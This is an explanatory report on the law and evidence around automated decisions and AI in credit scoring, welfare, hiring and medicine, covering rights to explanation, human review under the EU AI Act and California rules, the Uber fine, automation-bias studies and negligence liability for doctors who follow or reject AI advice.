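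A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The EU judges also ruled out national laws that generally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The title of datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* describes an Austrian provision on this point as illegal. CK might therefore never see the formula, but someone independent could check whether the firm's explanation matches it, a procedure the Houston teachers did not have.

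Even a good explanation may not show that a decision was mistaken. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a paper in which three researchers in Germany concluded that the most popular explanation methods cannot show this. In the four-factor example, the applicant can learn that card debt lowered her score by 15 points without learning whether people with her level of debt default more often. To find that out, someone would have to validate the score.

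### The firm that made the score or the firm that used it

American law places the duty to give reasons mainly on the lender. Under the U.S. Code, a lender that refuses credit partly because of a credit report must tell the applicant that the agency that supplied the report "did not make the decision" and cannot give the specific reasons for it. SCHUFA made almost the same argument in Europe and lost. The American lender must also disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent enquiries. According to the commentary, however, disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy the ECOA, because they explain the score and not the lender's refusal.

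An American lender therefore takes a legal risk if it buys a score it can't explain. This gives it good reason to demand information from the vendor or choose another vendor, and it is in a much better position to do so than the applicant. The ECOA also doesn't stop an applicant who sues from seeking the lender's credit standards through ordinary court discovery.

The EU rulings apply to the firm that knows the formula, but that firm may not know everything the applicant needs to know. In the four-factor example, an outside scoring firm could tell her that paying off her cards would raise her score from 160 to 180. Only the lender, which set the pass mark, could tell her that 180 would have got her the loan. The American lender knows the pass mark but may not know how the vendor calculated her points.

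A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit puts a duty on the lender as well. From 20 November 2026, people can ask a lender for a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing of their personal data, as SmarterArticles reports. They can also ask for human involvement and a review of the decision. The processing doesn't have to be the sole basis for the decision, so an applicant can ask without first proving that the lender drew strongly on a score. But an ordinary phone contract is probably not consumer credit, so a customer in CK's position would still have to rely on the GDPR.

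## Laws that require a human reviewer who understands the output, and tests of whether review works, 2018 to 2026

A borrower who asks for human involvement in a credit decision gains little if an employee just confirms the score. A company might also try to avoid the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions by paying someone to approve each one without reviewing it.

European data protection authorities tried to prevent token human review in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018, three months before the GDPR took effect. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, summarises their position that a reviewer who rubber-stamps every score doesn't take the decision outside the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority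 went a little further in a 2025 draft, which said reviewers must also use their power to overrule the algorithm when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

However, a statute that makes a tool compulsory can also remove the requirement for a human reviewer if it includes other safeguards, because the GDPR has an exception for decisions authorised by law. Britain has relaxed its own version of the rule. Since 5 February 2026 it has allowed most significant automated decisions if there are safeguards, such as a right to contest them, but it has kept tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

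### Oversight and explanation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets more detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists many of the uses in which people have challenged automated decisions, including welfare benefits, credit scoring, hiring and policing. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests that providers could meet part of this duty with standard "explanation cards". The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation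 bias, and disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, so a provider can comply even if the overseers never disagree with its system. But the Act would cause difficulty for an EU country that copied the statute behind the score of 44, because a caseworker could not have real authority to reverse a score that national law required him to follow. The EU rule would probably prevail, although the government could point out that Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

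Article 86 gives the person affected a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the decision if the person asks. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the explanation must cover "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the decision's main elements. Systems that run critical infrastructure are exempt.

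This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A person who faces a fully automated decision can usually rely on the GDPR instead, so Article 86 should matter most where a human took a real part. Article 86 is less clear about how much detail the deployer must give. "The program produced a score of 44, and we stop payments below 50" describes the program's role and arguably the main element of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues for much more in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says an explanation should let people recognise a violation of their rights, and should therefore include the system's purpose and the specific personal data it used.

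### A postponement until 2027

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU passed an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that by October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

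The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 or 86. The EU did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that Article 86 will have practical effect only from the later date. This is probably correct, though someone refused a benefit this autumn could argue that Annex III already lists the system that assessed her.

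The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), generally exempts systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank could therefore keep using an old scoring system indefinitely without meeting the new duties, as long as it did not significantly change the design.

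The amendment also weakened a duty already in force. Organisations that use AI previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers thought the stricter duty was unsuitable for many organisations and too burdensome for small firms.

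### California's definition of a reviewer

California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decisions in July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them that September. From 1 January 2027, the duties apply to businesses, but not government agencies, that use automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare.

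The rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision based on that analysis. The reviewer doesn't have to know how the technology calculated the output.

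Under this definition, only a business without such a reviewer must tell people about the technology before using it, explain its logic and their result on request, and usually let them opt out. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially helped a human to decide, but the agency dropped that wording in 2025. The final version gives businesses equally good reason to appoint competent reviewers or to describe incompetent ones as competent. An applicant who receives no notice will find it hard to tell which the business has done.

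### The fine on Uber

The Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. In a decision dated 17 August 2026, it fined Uber €824,990,000 for its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, but the case began in France, where more than 170 drivers complained through a human rights group in 2020.

Uber's software temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers it flagged for possible fraud, for example for appearing to take unnecessary detours. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, permanently if the ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The Dutch authority found that these were fully automated decisions, which the GDPR prohibited, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions*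 (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out fraud suspensions and other years. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the legal maximum of 4%.

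Uber has stopped the conduct and appealed against the fine. No court had given a final ruling by 8 October 2026, when the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, published its summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The drivers receive none of the fine, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them, is preparing a class action for compensation.

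On the authority's findings, this was an easy case because nobody reviewed the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had faced a harder one in 2023, when Uber argued that its staff had reviewed fraud accusations against several drivers before deactivating the drivers' accounts. The court was not convinced that the review was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. A court can sensibly ask about both, and a company with genuine reviewers could answer easily.

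In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR's article on automated decisions. The new text would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. In PPC Land's view, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text.

### Do people notice when the tool is wrong?

All these laws assume that a competent person with enough authority will catch at least some of a tool's mistakes. Psychologists had reason to doubt this by 1999, when Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave American students a simulated flying task. Students who watched the instruments without help responded to 97% of the events that mattered. Others had a computer aid that usually worked but sometimes failed to announce an event, and they responded to only 59% of the events it missed. When the aid gave a recommendation that the instruments showed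 to be wrong, they followed it about two-thirds of the time.

Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow a tool's wrong suggestions, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

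Training in AI may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other doctors. The trial was small, but 20 hours is probably more training than most benefits officials will get.

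However, officials don't automatically follow an algorithm's output. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants decided which of several teachers should lose their contract. Some saw a prediction from an algorithm, and others saw the same prediction from a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, the 904 participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this "selective adherence".

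Their third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and again found no special deference to the algorithm, but the ethnic pattern did not appear. It took place soon after a Dutch scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more careful, in which case that extra care might fade.

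Following a tool selectively can be worse for some people than always following it. An official who overrides harsh scores only for people he finds sympathetic adds his own bias to the tool's, yet the number of overrides on record makes his review appear to work.

Reviewers also have difficulty noticing bias that appears only across many cases. In research that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one. Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose between job applicants. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When the advice strongly favoured one race, they followed it in up to 90% of cases. A single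 recommendation to interview one qualified person over another looks reasonable, so the reviewer has no obvious reason to object.

### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

Most of these experiments used invented cases, and the participants had little to lose. A technical fault in Pennsylvania provided evidence from real decisions. Since 2016, staff who answer Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20. The score estimates the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Staff then decide whether to investigate, but for the highest scores they must investigate unless a supervisor approves an exception.

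After the launch, the county discovered that the system had miscalculated some inputs, so staff had seen scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it.

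The staff may have ignored the tool and made the decisions they would have made anyway, so that they seemed to catch its errors without noticing any. But the researchers also found that staff had changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were paying some attention to it. They had a great advantage over the students in the flight simulator, because they had heard the caller's allegations, which the tool did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves.

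The Allegheny result therefore supports human review where reviewers have independent information and the power to use it, but the AI Act depends on a broader conclusion. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later studied the same county and found that the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20% if the tool had decided alone, and that the staff reduced it to 9%.

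The blog post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* objects that there is no evidence that human oversight works. The wider evidence is discouraging, although Allegheny is an exception. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than the people alone when they were more accurate than the AI. When the AI was more accurate, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone, so requiring a human reviewer could worsen the results of a very good tool.

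### When an explanation helps

An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, although lawmakers hope it will help the reviewer spot mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes about unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted these participants.

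AI models that explain their answers in fluent prose raise the same concern. Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people questions to answer with the help of a language model. The model's explanations made participants rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found a case in which explanations did reduce overreliance. Participants looked for the exit from a maze using suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. They followed fewer wrong suggestions when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested answer much quicker to check.

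These results fit together reasonably well if an explanation helps only when it points to something the reviewer can check. The caseworker could find the mistake in a minute if the explanation said "Her score fell because the file shows no spinal condition", but not if it listed weights for 60 medical codes. The woman could also correct the first explanation, which is a good reason to send it to her too. But many people won't ask for help. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

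### Blame, and ways to make review real

If reviewers usually can't catch a tool's mistakes, a law that requires human review may mainly provide someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2022 the public policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that these policies legitimise flawed tools and shift responsibility away from the people who bought or built the tools. Green would instead require an agency to prove, before using a tool, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works.

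The AI Act partly supports the objection. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that if a system causes harm, it will matter whether overseers followed the provider's instructions. A provider could instruct overseers to check everything, and a deployer could then allow them two minutes per file.

Reviewers may also agree with a tool's output to protect themselves, as judges may when they follow a harsh risk score. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) notes that people may follow a computer's advice to limit their own responsibility, and that many lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise.

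These objections are more to poor working conditions than to review itself, and an employer can change most of those conditions. A reviewer with 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is rarely enough to read a new medical report. The employer can assign fewer files, provide the underlying records and apply the same rule on written reasons whether reviewers agree or disagree with the tool. It can also check how often reviewers agree with the tool, since someone who has approved 5,000 results in a row is probably not reading them.

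However, agreement rates can mislead. Suppose that a tool gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong:

| Reviewer | Agrees with the tool | Tool's errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides 40 answers after reading the files | 96% | 32 | 8 | 26 |
| Overrides 40 answers at random | 96% | 2 | 38 | 86 |

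The last two reviewers have the same agreement rate, but one nearly halves the number of errors and the other greatly increases it. To tell them apart, an organisation has to know which answers were wrong. It could have experts re-examine a sample of cases, or plant a few files with deliberately wrong scores and correct them before they affect anyone. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures, and Allegheny County accidentally ran a test of this kind.

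Neither Article 14 nor California's definition requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Courts could encourage this. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that American judges defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. If those audits covered only the software, an agency with an accurate tool could earn deference even if its reviewer never read the files. The audits would be more useful if they also gave reviewers some wrong scores to see whether they caught them.

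## Negligence for following, overriding or not using AI, 1932 to 2026

Patients can sue a doctor who fails to catch an AI's mistake, and they may also be able to sue one who rejects an AI's good advice or never uses the AI. Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care, and a court decides afterwards what that involved, so a duty to use a tool can arise before any statute mentions it.

### Radios on tugboats

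The best-known American example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage in Delaware at about midnight, in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of "fresh to strong" winds about two hours before the tugs passed the anchorage, and four other tows had already taken shelter there, partly because of an earlier and milder forecast. The masters of the Hooper and the Montrose received neither forecast because their radios, which were their own property and "partly a toy", were not working.

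No law required a tug to carry a radio receiver, and only one shipping line supplied them to its tugs. Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but thought a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave the masters a warning they could not get any other way. The Montrose's master testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received the evening forecast, which made it easy to show that the lack of a radio contributed to the loss. The barges had leaked badly, so the tugs' owner had to pay only half of the barge owner's loss.

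Judge Learned Hand did not have to condemn an entire industry in *The T.J. Hooper*, though lawyers often cite the case as proof that a court can. Some tugs had radios and some did not, and the trial judge had found that carrying one was almost universal. The duty was also modest, since it required use of the radio but left the master to decide how to act on the forecast.

Courts have usually deferred more to doctors than Hand did to tug owners. In England, under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did, provided that opinion withstands logical analysis. American courts traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors did, though courts in some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done. But in 1974 the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple glaucoma test,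 although the profession did not routinely test people that young. In most cases, doctors will probably have a duty to use medical AI only after the profession has adopted it, but a court could impose one sooner if the tool were cheap and clearly effective.

### Following or rejecting a tool's advice

Suppose that a hospital's AI recommends doses of a chemotherapy drug. Doctors normally give 900 mg every three weeks. The AI sometimes recommends that dose and sometimes 4,500 mg. Its advice is "right" if the patient would do better on the recommended dose than on the alternative. Under a standard set by professional practice, the doctor's position is roughly this:

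| Doctor's choice | The AI was | Does the choice cause harm? | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Right | No | No |
| Follows | Wrong | Yes | Not if the AI recommended the usual dose; probably if it recommended the unusual one |
| Rejects | Right | Yes | Probably if the AI recommended the usual dose; not if it recommended the unusual one |
| Rejects | Wrong | No | No |

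Negligence requires harm, so a doctor who approves correct advice without reading it owes the patient no damages. When there is harm, the AI's advice matters less than whether the doctor gave the usual dose. A doctor who gave the usual 900 mg did what her colleagues would have done, even if the AI correctly recommended 4,500 mg. A doctor who gave five times the usual dose would need a better reason than a program's recommendation.

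Price, Gerke and Cohen warned in 2019 that this would discourage doctors from accepting unusual advice that would help their patients. The table may also change as AI becomes more common. If most oncologists start following the program's doses, 4,500 mg could become the accepted treatment for some patients, and a doctor who chose 900 mg would have to justify the lower dose.

Courts never see the cases in which a doctor was right to reject the AI, because those patients have no reason to sue. If a doctor had the same record as the reviewer who corrected 32 of a tool's errors and changed 8 correct answers to wrong ones, up to 8 patients could sue her, and the courts would not hear about the 32 errors she corrected.

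Few real claims have tested any of this. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 article summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

### How mock jurors judged doctors

Most of the evidence about liability comes from experiments. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the chemotherapy example on a sample chosen to represent American adults. Each participant read one of four versions, all of which ended with harm to the patient, and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Higher ratings meant less blame. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after excluding participants for failed comprehension checks or other problems.

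Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the judge appoints, and have no lay jury. The average ratings were:

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
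|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Usual dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The doctor who rejected the unusual dose and the doctor who accepted the usual one both gave 900 mg, but the Americans in 2020 rated the first more than a point lower. They would have rated the two equally if only professional practice mattered, so they seem to have cared about both what doctors normally do and what the AI recommended. Contrary to the 2019 warning, accepting the unusual dose was slightly safer for the doctor than rejecting it.

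Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, and the order of the four ratings is the same. But the penalty for rejecting the usual dose fell from 1.90 points to 0.71, and none of the three new groups clearly distinguished between accepting and rejecting the unusual dose. The German doctors rated accepting either dose about equally. A German court expert who shared their view would not fault a colleague for following unusual advice from a hospital's AI.

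In radiology the AI's effect was larger. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. That share fell to 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

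Evidence of the AI's error rate made jurors more forgiving. Only a third of participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed and the researchers told them how often its "all clear" results were wrong. Hospitals therefore have a legal as well as a medical reason to validate their tools and keep the results.

A follow-up in March 2026 asked 282 people whether a radiologist had failed in her duty. Nearly 75% thought she had if she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if she had also read it before seeing the AI's result, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Reading every scan twice takes time, but it lets the radiologist form her own opinion before automation bias can influence it.

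These experiments are better evidence of what changes jurors' minds than of how often doctors would lose. American doctors win most malpractice cases that reach a jury, yet more than half of the mock jurors sided with the patient even when the case involved no AI. The mock jurors read a short description and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together. In the chemotherapy experiments, participants did not decide liability, and even the lowest average, 3.87, was close to the middle of the scale. Most claims settle before trial, although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind and may well use findings like these.

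### The UK's legal statement on AI harms

English lawyers had almost no judgments to work from when the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its Legal Statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, on 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Six barristers drafted the statement, which is persuasive but does not bind judges. The taskforce points out that English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

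The drafters conclude that English law needs no new liability regime for AI. They treat AI as a tool that professionals must use with the same reasonable care and skill as any other. Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* quotes their examples of carelessness. Professionals may be negligent if they don't investigate a system before using it on client work, especially if the provider is untested, or if they don't ensure that someone has tested it enough for the task. A professional who doesn't supervise the system's output "is likely to be found negligent".

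Professionals must also be able to explain to clients, "at a minimum, in broad terms", how the AI works. This duty requires them to understand its general method, but not to give reasons for individual outputs. A radiologist could meet it by knowing what the program looks for and where it tends to fail, even if she didn't know why it had flagged a particular scan. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises clinicians who consult a chatbot to record their prompt, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it.

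A professional can also be negligent for not using AI if a competent colleague would have used it. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), one of the taskforce's examples is a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and available at reasonable cost. Others are an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud in huge numbers of similar transactions, and a solicitor who doesn't advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a large volume of documents. Hand relied on similar facts about the radio, but he was willing to reject a whole trade's practice, whereas an English court would start from the practice of competent radiologists. A radiologist employed by a hospital may have no say in what software it buys, so a patient might do better to sue the hospital.

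Hospitals are further exposed because their duty to patients is "non-delegable", meaning they cannot pass it to a contractor. If a health service trust uses a defective diagnostic tool, it cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) interprets the statement to mean that the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not careless in allowing the tool. This would help a patient whose doctor reasonably trusted a wrong result. However, it may not amount to strict liability, because English courts generally treat such a duty as one to ensure that *someone* takes care, so the patient might still have to show that the developer was careless.

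A trust that pays damages can try to recover the money from the developer under their contract or a 1978 statute on sharing liability. The patient will usually find it harder to hold the developer strictly liable, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective goods, which may include a scanner with built-in AI but probably not pure software such as a chatbot. The Law Commission intends to review the Act.

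The patient must also prove that proper care would have prevented the harm, which can be difficult if nobody knows what the AI would have advised under different circumstances. The taskforce suggests that experts could rerun the system with different inputs, although that works less well if the vendor has since replaced the model. If a developer or professional should have kept records but didn't, a court may give the patient the benefit of the doubt, as Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI*. A court may not always need to explain the output, since the Australian judge in *Bathurst* found negligence without fully explaining S&P's model.

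The statement covers public authorities' use of AI only in private claims, such as a patient's claim against a hospital. It would therefore be of little use to the woman with the score of 44 if she challenged the decision itself.

### When American clinicians must be able to check the software

American law addresses a clinician's understanding more directly, in a rule about which software counts as a medical device. Congress changed the definition in 2016 to exclude some programs that advise clinicians, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA regulates devices, so companies can sell the excluded programs without its review.

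To qualify, a program must advise a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient. A program that recommends a lower dose might pass if it also shows the kidney test and the guideline behind its advice, but would fail if it displayed only the dose. Under the statute, software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, so the radiologists' tools would be devices however well they explained their results.

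Failing the test doesn't make a program illegal, but the company must then meet the FDA's requirements for devices, which can include evidence that the program is safe and effective. Congress in effect let a clinician's ability to check the advice replace validation by a regulator. This is reasonable if clinicians do check, but the test concerns only whether the software is intended to let them. A program whose users accept all its advice can therefore pass, as it can under the EU's Article 14.

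The FDA revised its guidance on the test on 6 January 2026. Its commissioner presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation", but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that many existing policies remain. According to the National Law Review, the agency removed most of the language that automatically disqualified software for urgent decisions. The FDA now considers urgency and the level of automation when assessing whether a clinician can independently review the advice. This is sensible, because an explanation is of little use to a doctor who has no time to read it.

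Since 1 May 2025, another American rule has required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify "patient care decision support tools" that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These tools range from AI systems to flowcharts on paper. The federal health department issued the rule in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money.

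For years, a widely used formula for kidney function adjusted the results of Black patients upwards, which made their kidneys appear healthier and could delay their referral for a transplant. A hospital could find that problem by reading the formula. The required search for suspect inputs is less likely to reveal the problem in a program that doesn't use race but relies on something associated with it, such as past spending on care. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a program.

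In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider rule's protections for gender identity. The duties concerning race, age and disability in clinical tools remained in force at the end of that year.

### Explanations and defensive medicine

Doctors sometimes order unnecessary tests or avoid high-risk patients to protect themselves from lawsuits, a practice known as defensive medicine. In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) argue that automatically agreeing with an AI could become a new form of it. They compare an "Oracle", which gives a diagnosis without reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which explains its diagnosis as a doctor would.

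In their model, a doctor who rejects the Oracle's correct diagnosis bears the whole cost of the patient's claim, while one who accepts a wrong diagnosis may share that cost with the manufacturer. Suppose a claim costs €100,000, the doctor would pay half if she had agreed with the Oracle, and the Oracle is right only 40% of the time. Agreeing costs her an average of €30,000 (60% of €50,000) and disagreeing costs €40,000 (40% of €100,000), so she is financially safer following the Oracle even though it is usually wrong. If she pays half, agreeing is cheaper whenever the Oracle is right more than a third of the time. If she had to pay the full cost of either mistake, agreeing would be cheaper only when the Oracle was right more than half the time.

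With the AI Colleague, the doctor is fully liable for accepting a wrong diagnosis, because the explanation gave her a chance to notice the error. She can therefore reduce her liability by checking. How much she gains depends on the AI's accuracy, the clarity of its explanations and her own diligence. For an AI that is right 70% of the time and a doctor with 80% of the diligence of a perfect one, the model gives these average costs on a €100,000 claim:

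| Clarity of the explanation | Doctor accepts everything | Doctor checks each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | €30,000 | €17,400 |
| Half as clear | €30,000 | €30,700 |

With a perfect explanation, checking nearly halves her expected liability. With the poorer one, she would miss more of the AI's errors and wrongly reject more of its correct answers, so she would do slightly better to stop checking. Wei and colleagues conclude that regulators should consider explainability as well as accuracy when they certify diagnostic AI.

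The argument about the Oracle is persuasive, and it fits the mock jurors' harsh view of radiologists who disagreed with a correct AI. It is weaker where the AI recommends something unusual, since a doctor who rejects that advice can usually defend herself by pointing to normal practice. The case for the AI Colleague depends on clearer explanations helping doctors find errors. The apartment-price experiment suggests that they may not, in which case an explanation could increase doctors' liability without improving their decisions.

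In this model, an explanation moves liability from the manufacturer to the doctor, so manufacturers would have a reason to supply explanations that sound convincing, whether or not they help anyone find a mistake. The researchers would hold a manufacturer liable if an explanation misrepresented how the AI had reached its diagnosis, but a doctor or patient could rarely prove that without access to the system.

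## A care-funding algorithm that assessors may not override: Australia, 2025 to 2026

Since 1 November 2025, when an older person in Australia applies for long-term help at home, the aged-care assessor has had to accept the funding level that a government algorithm calculates, even if the assessor thinks it is clinically wrong. A doctor, by contrast, is free to reject an AI's advice, though she may have to defend her choice in court. Few duties to follow a tool are as plain as the assessors' duty, and some of the officials' messages about it are now public.

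The money comes from Support at Home, a national program that pays for services such as nursing and cleaning so that older people can stay out of residential care. It has eight ongoing funding levels, worth about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year when the program began.

### From an interview to a funding level

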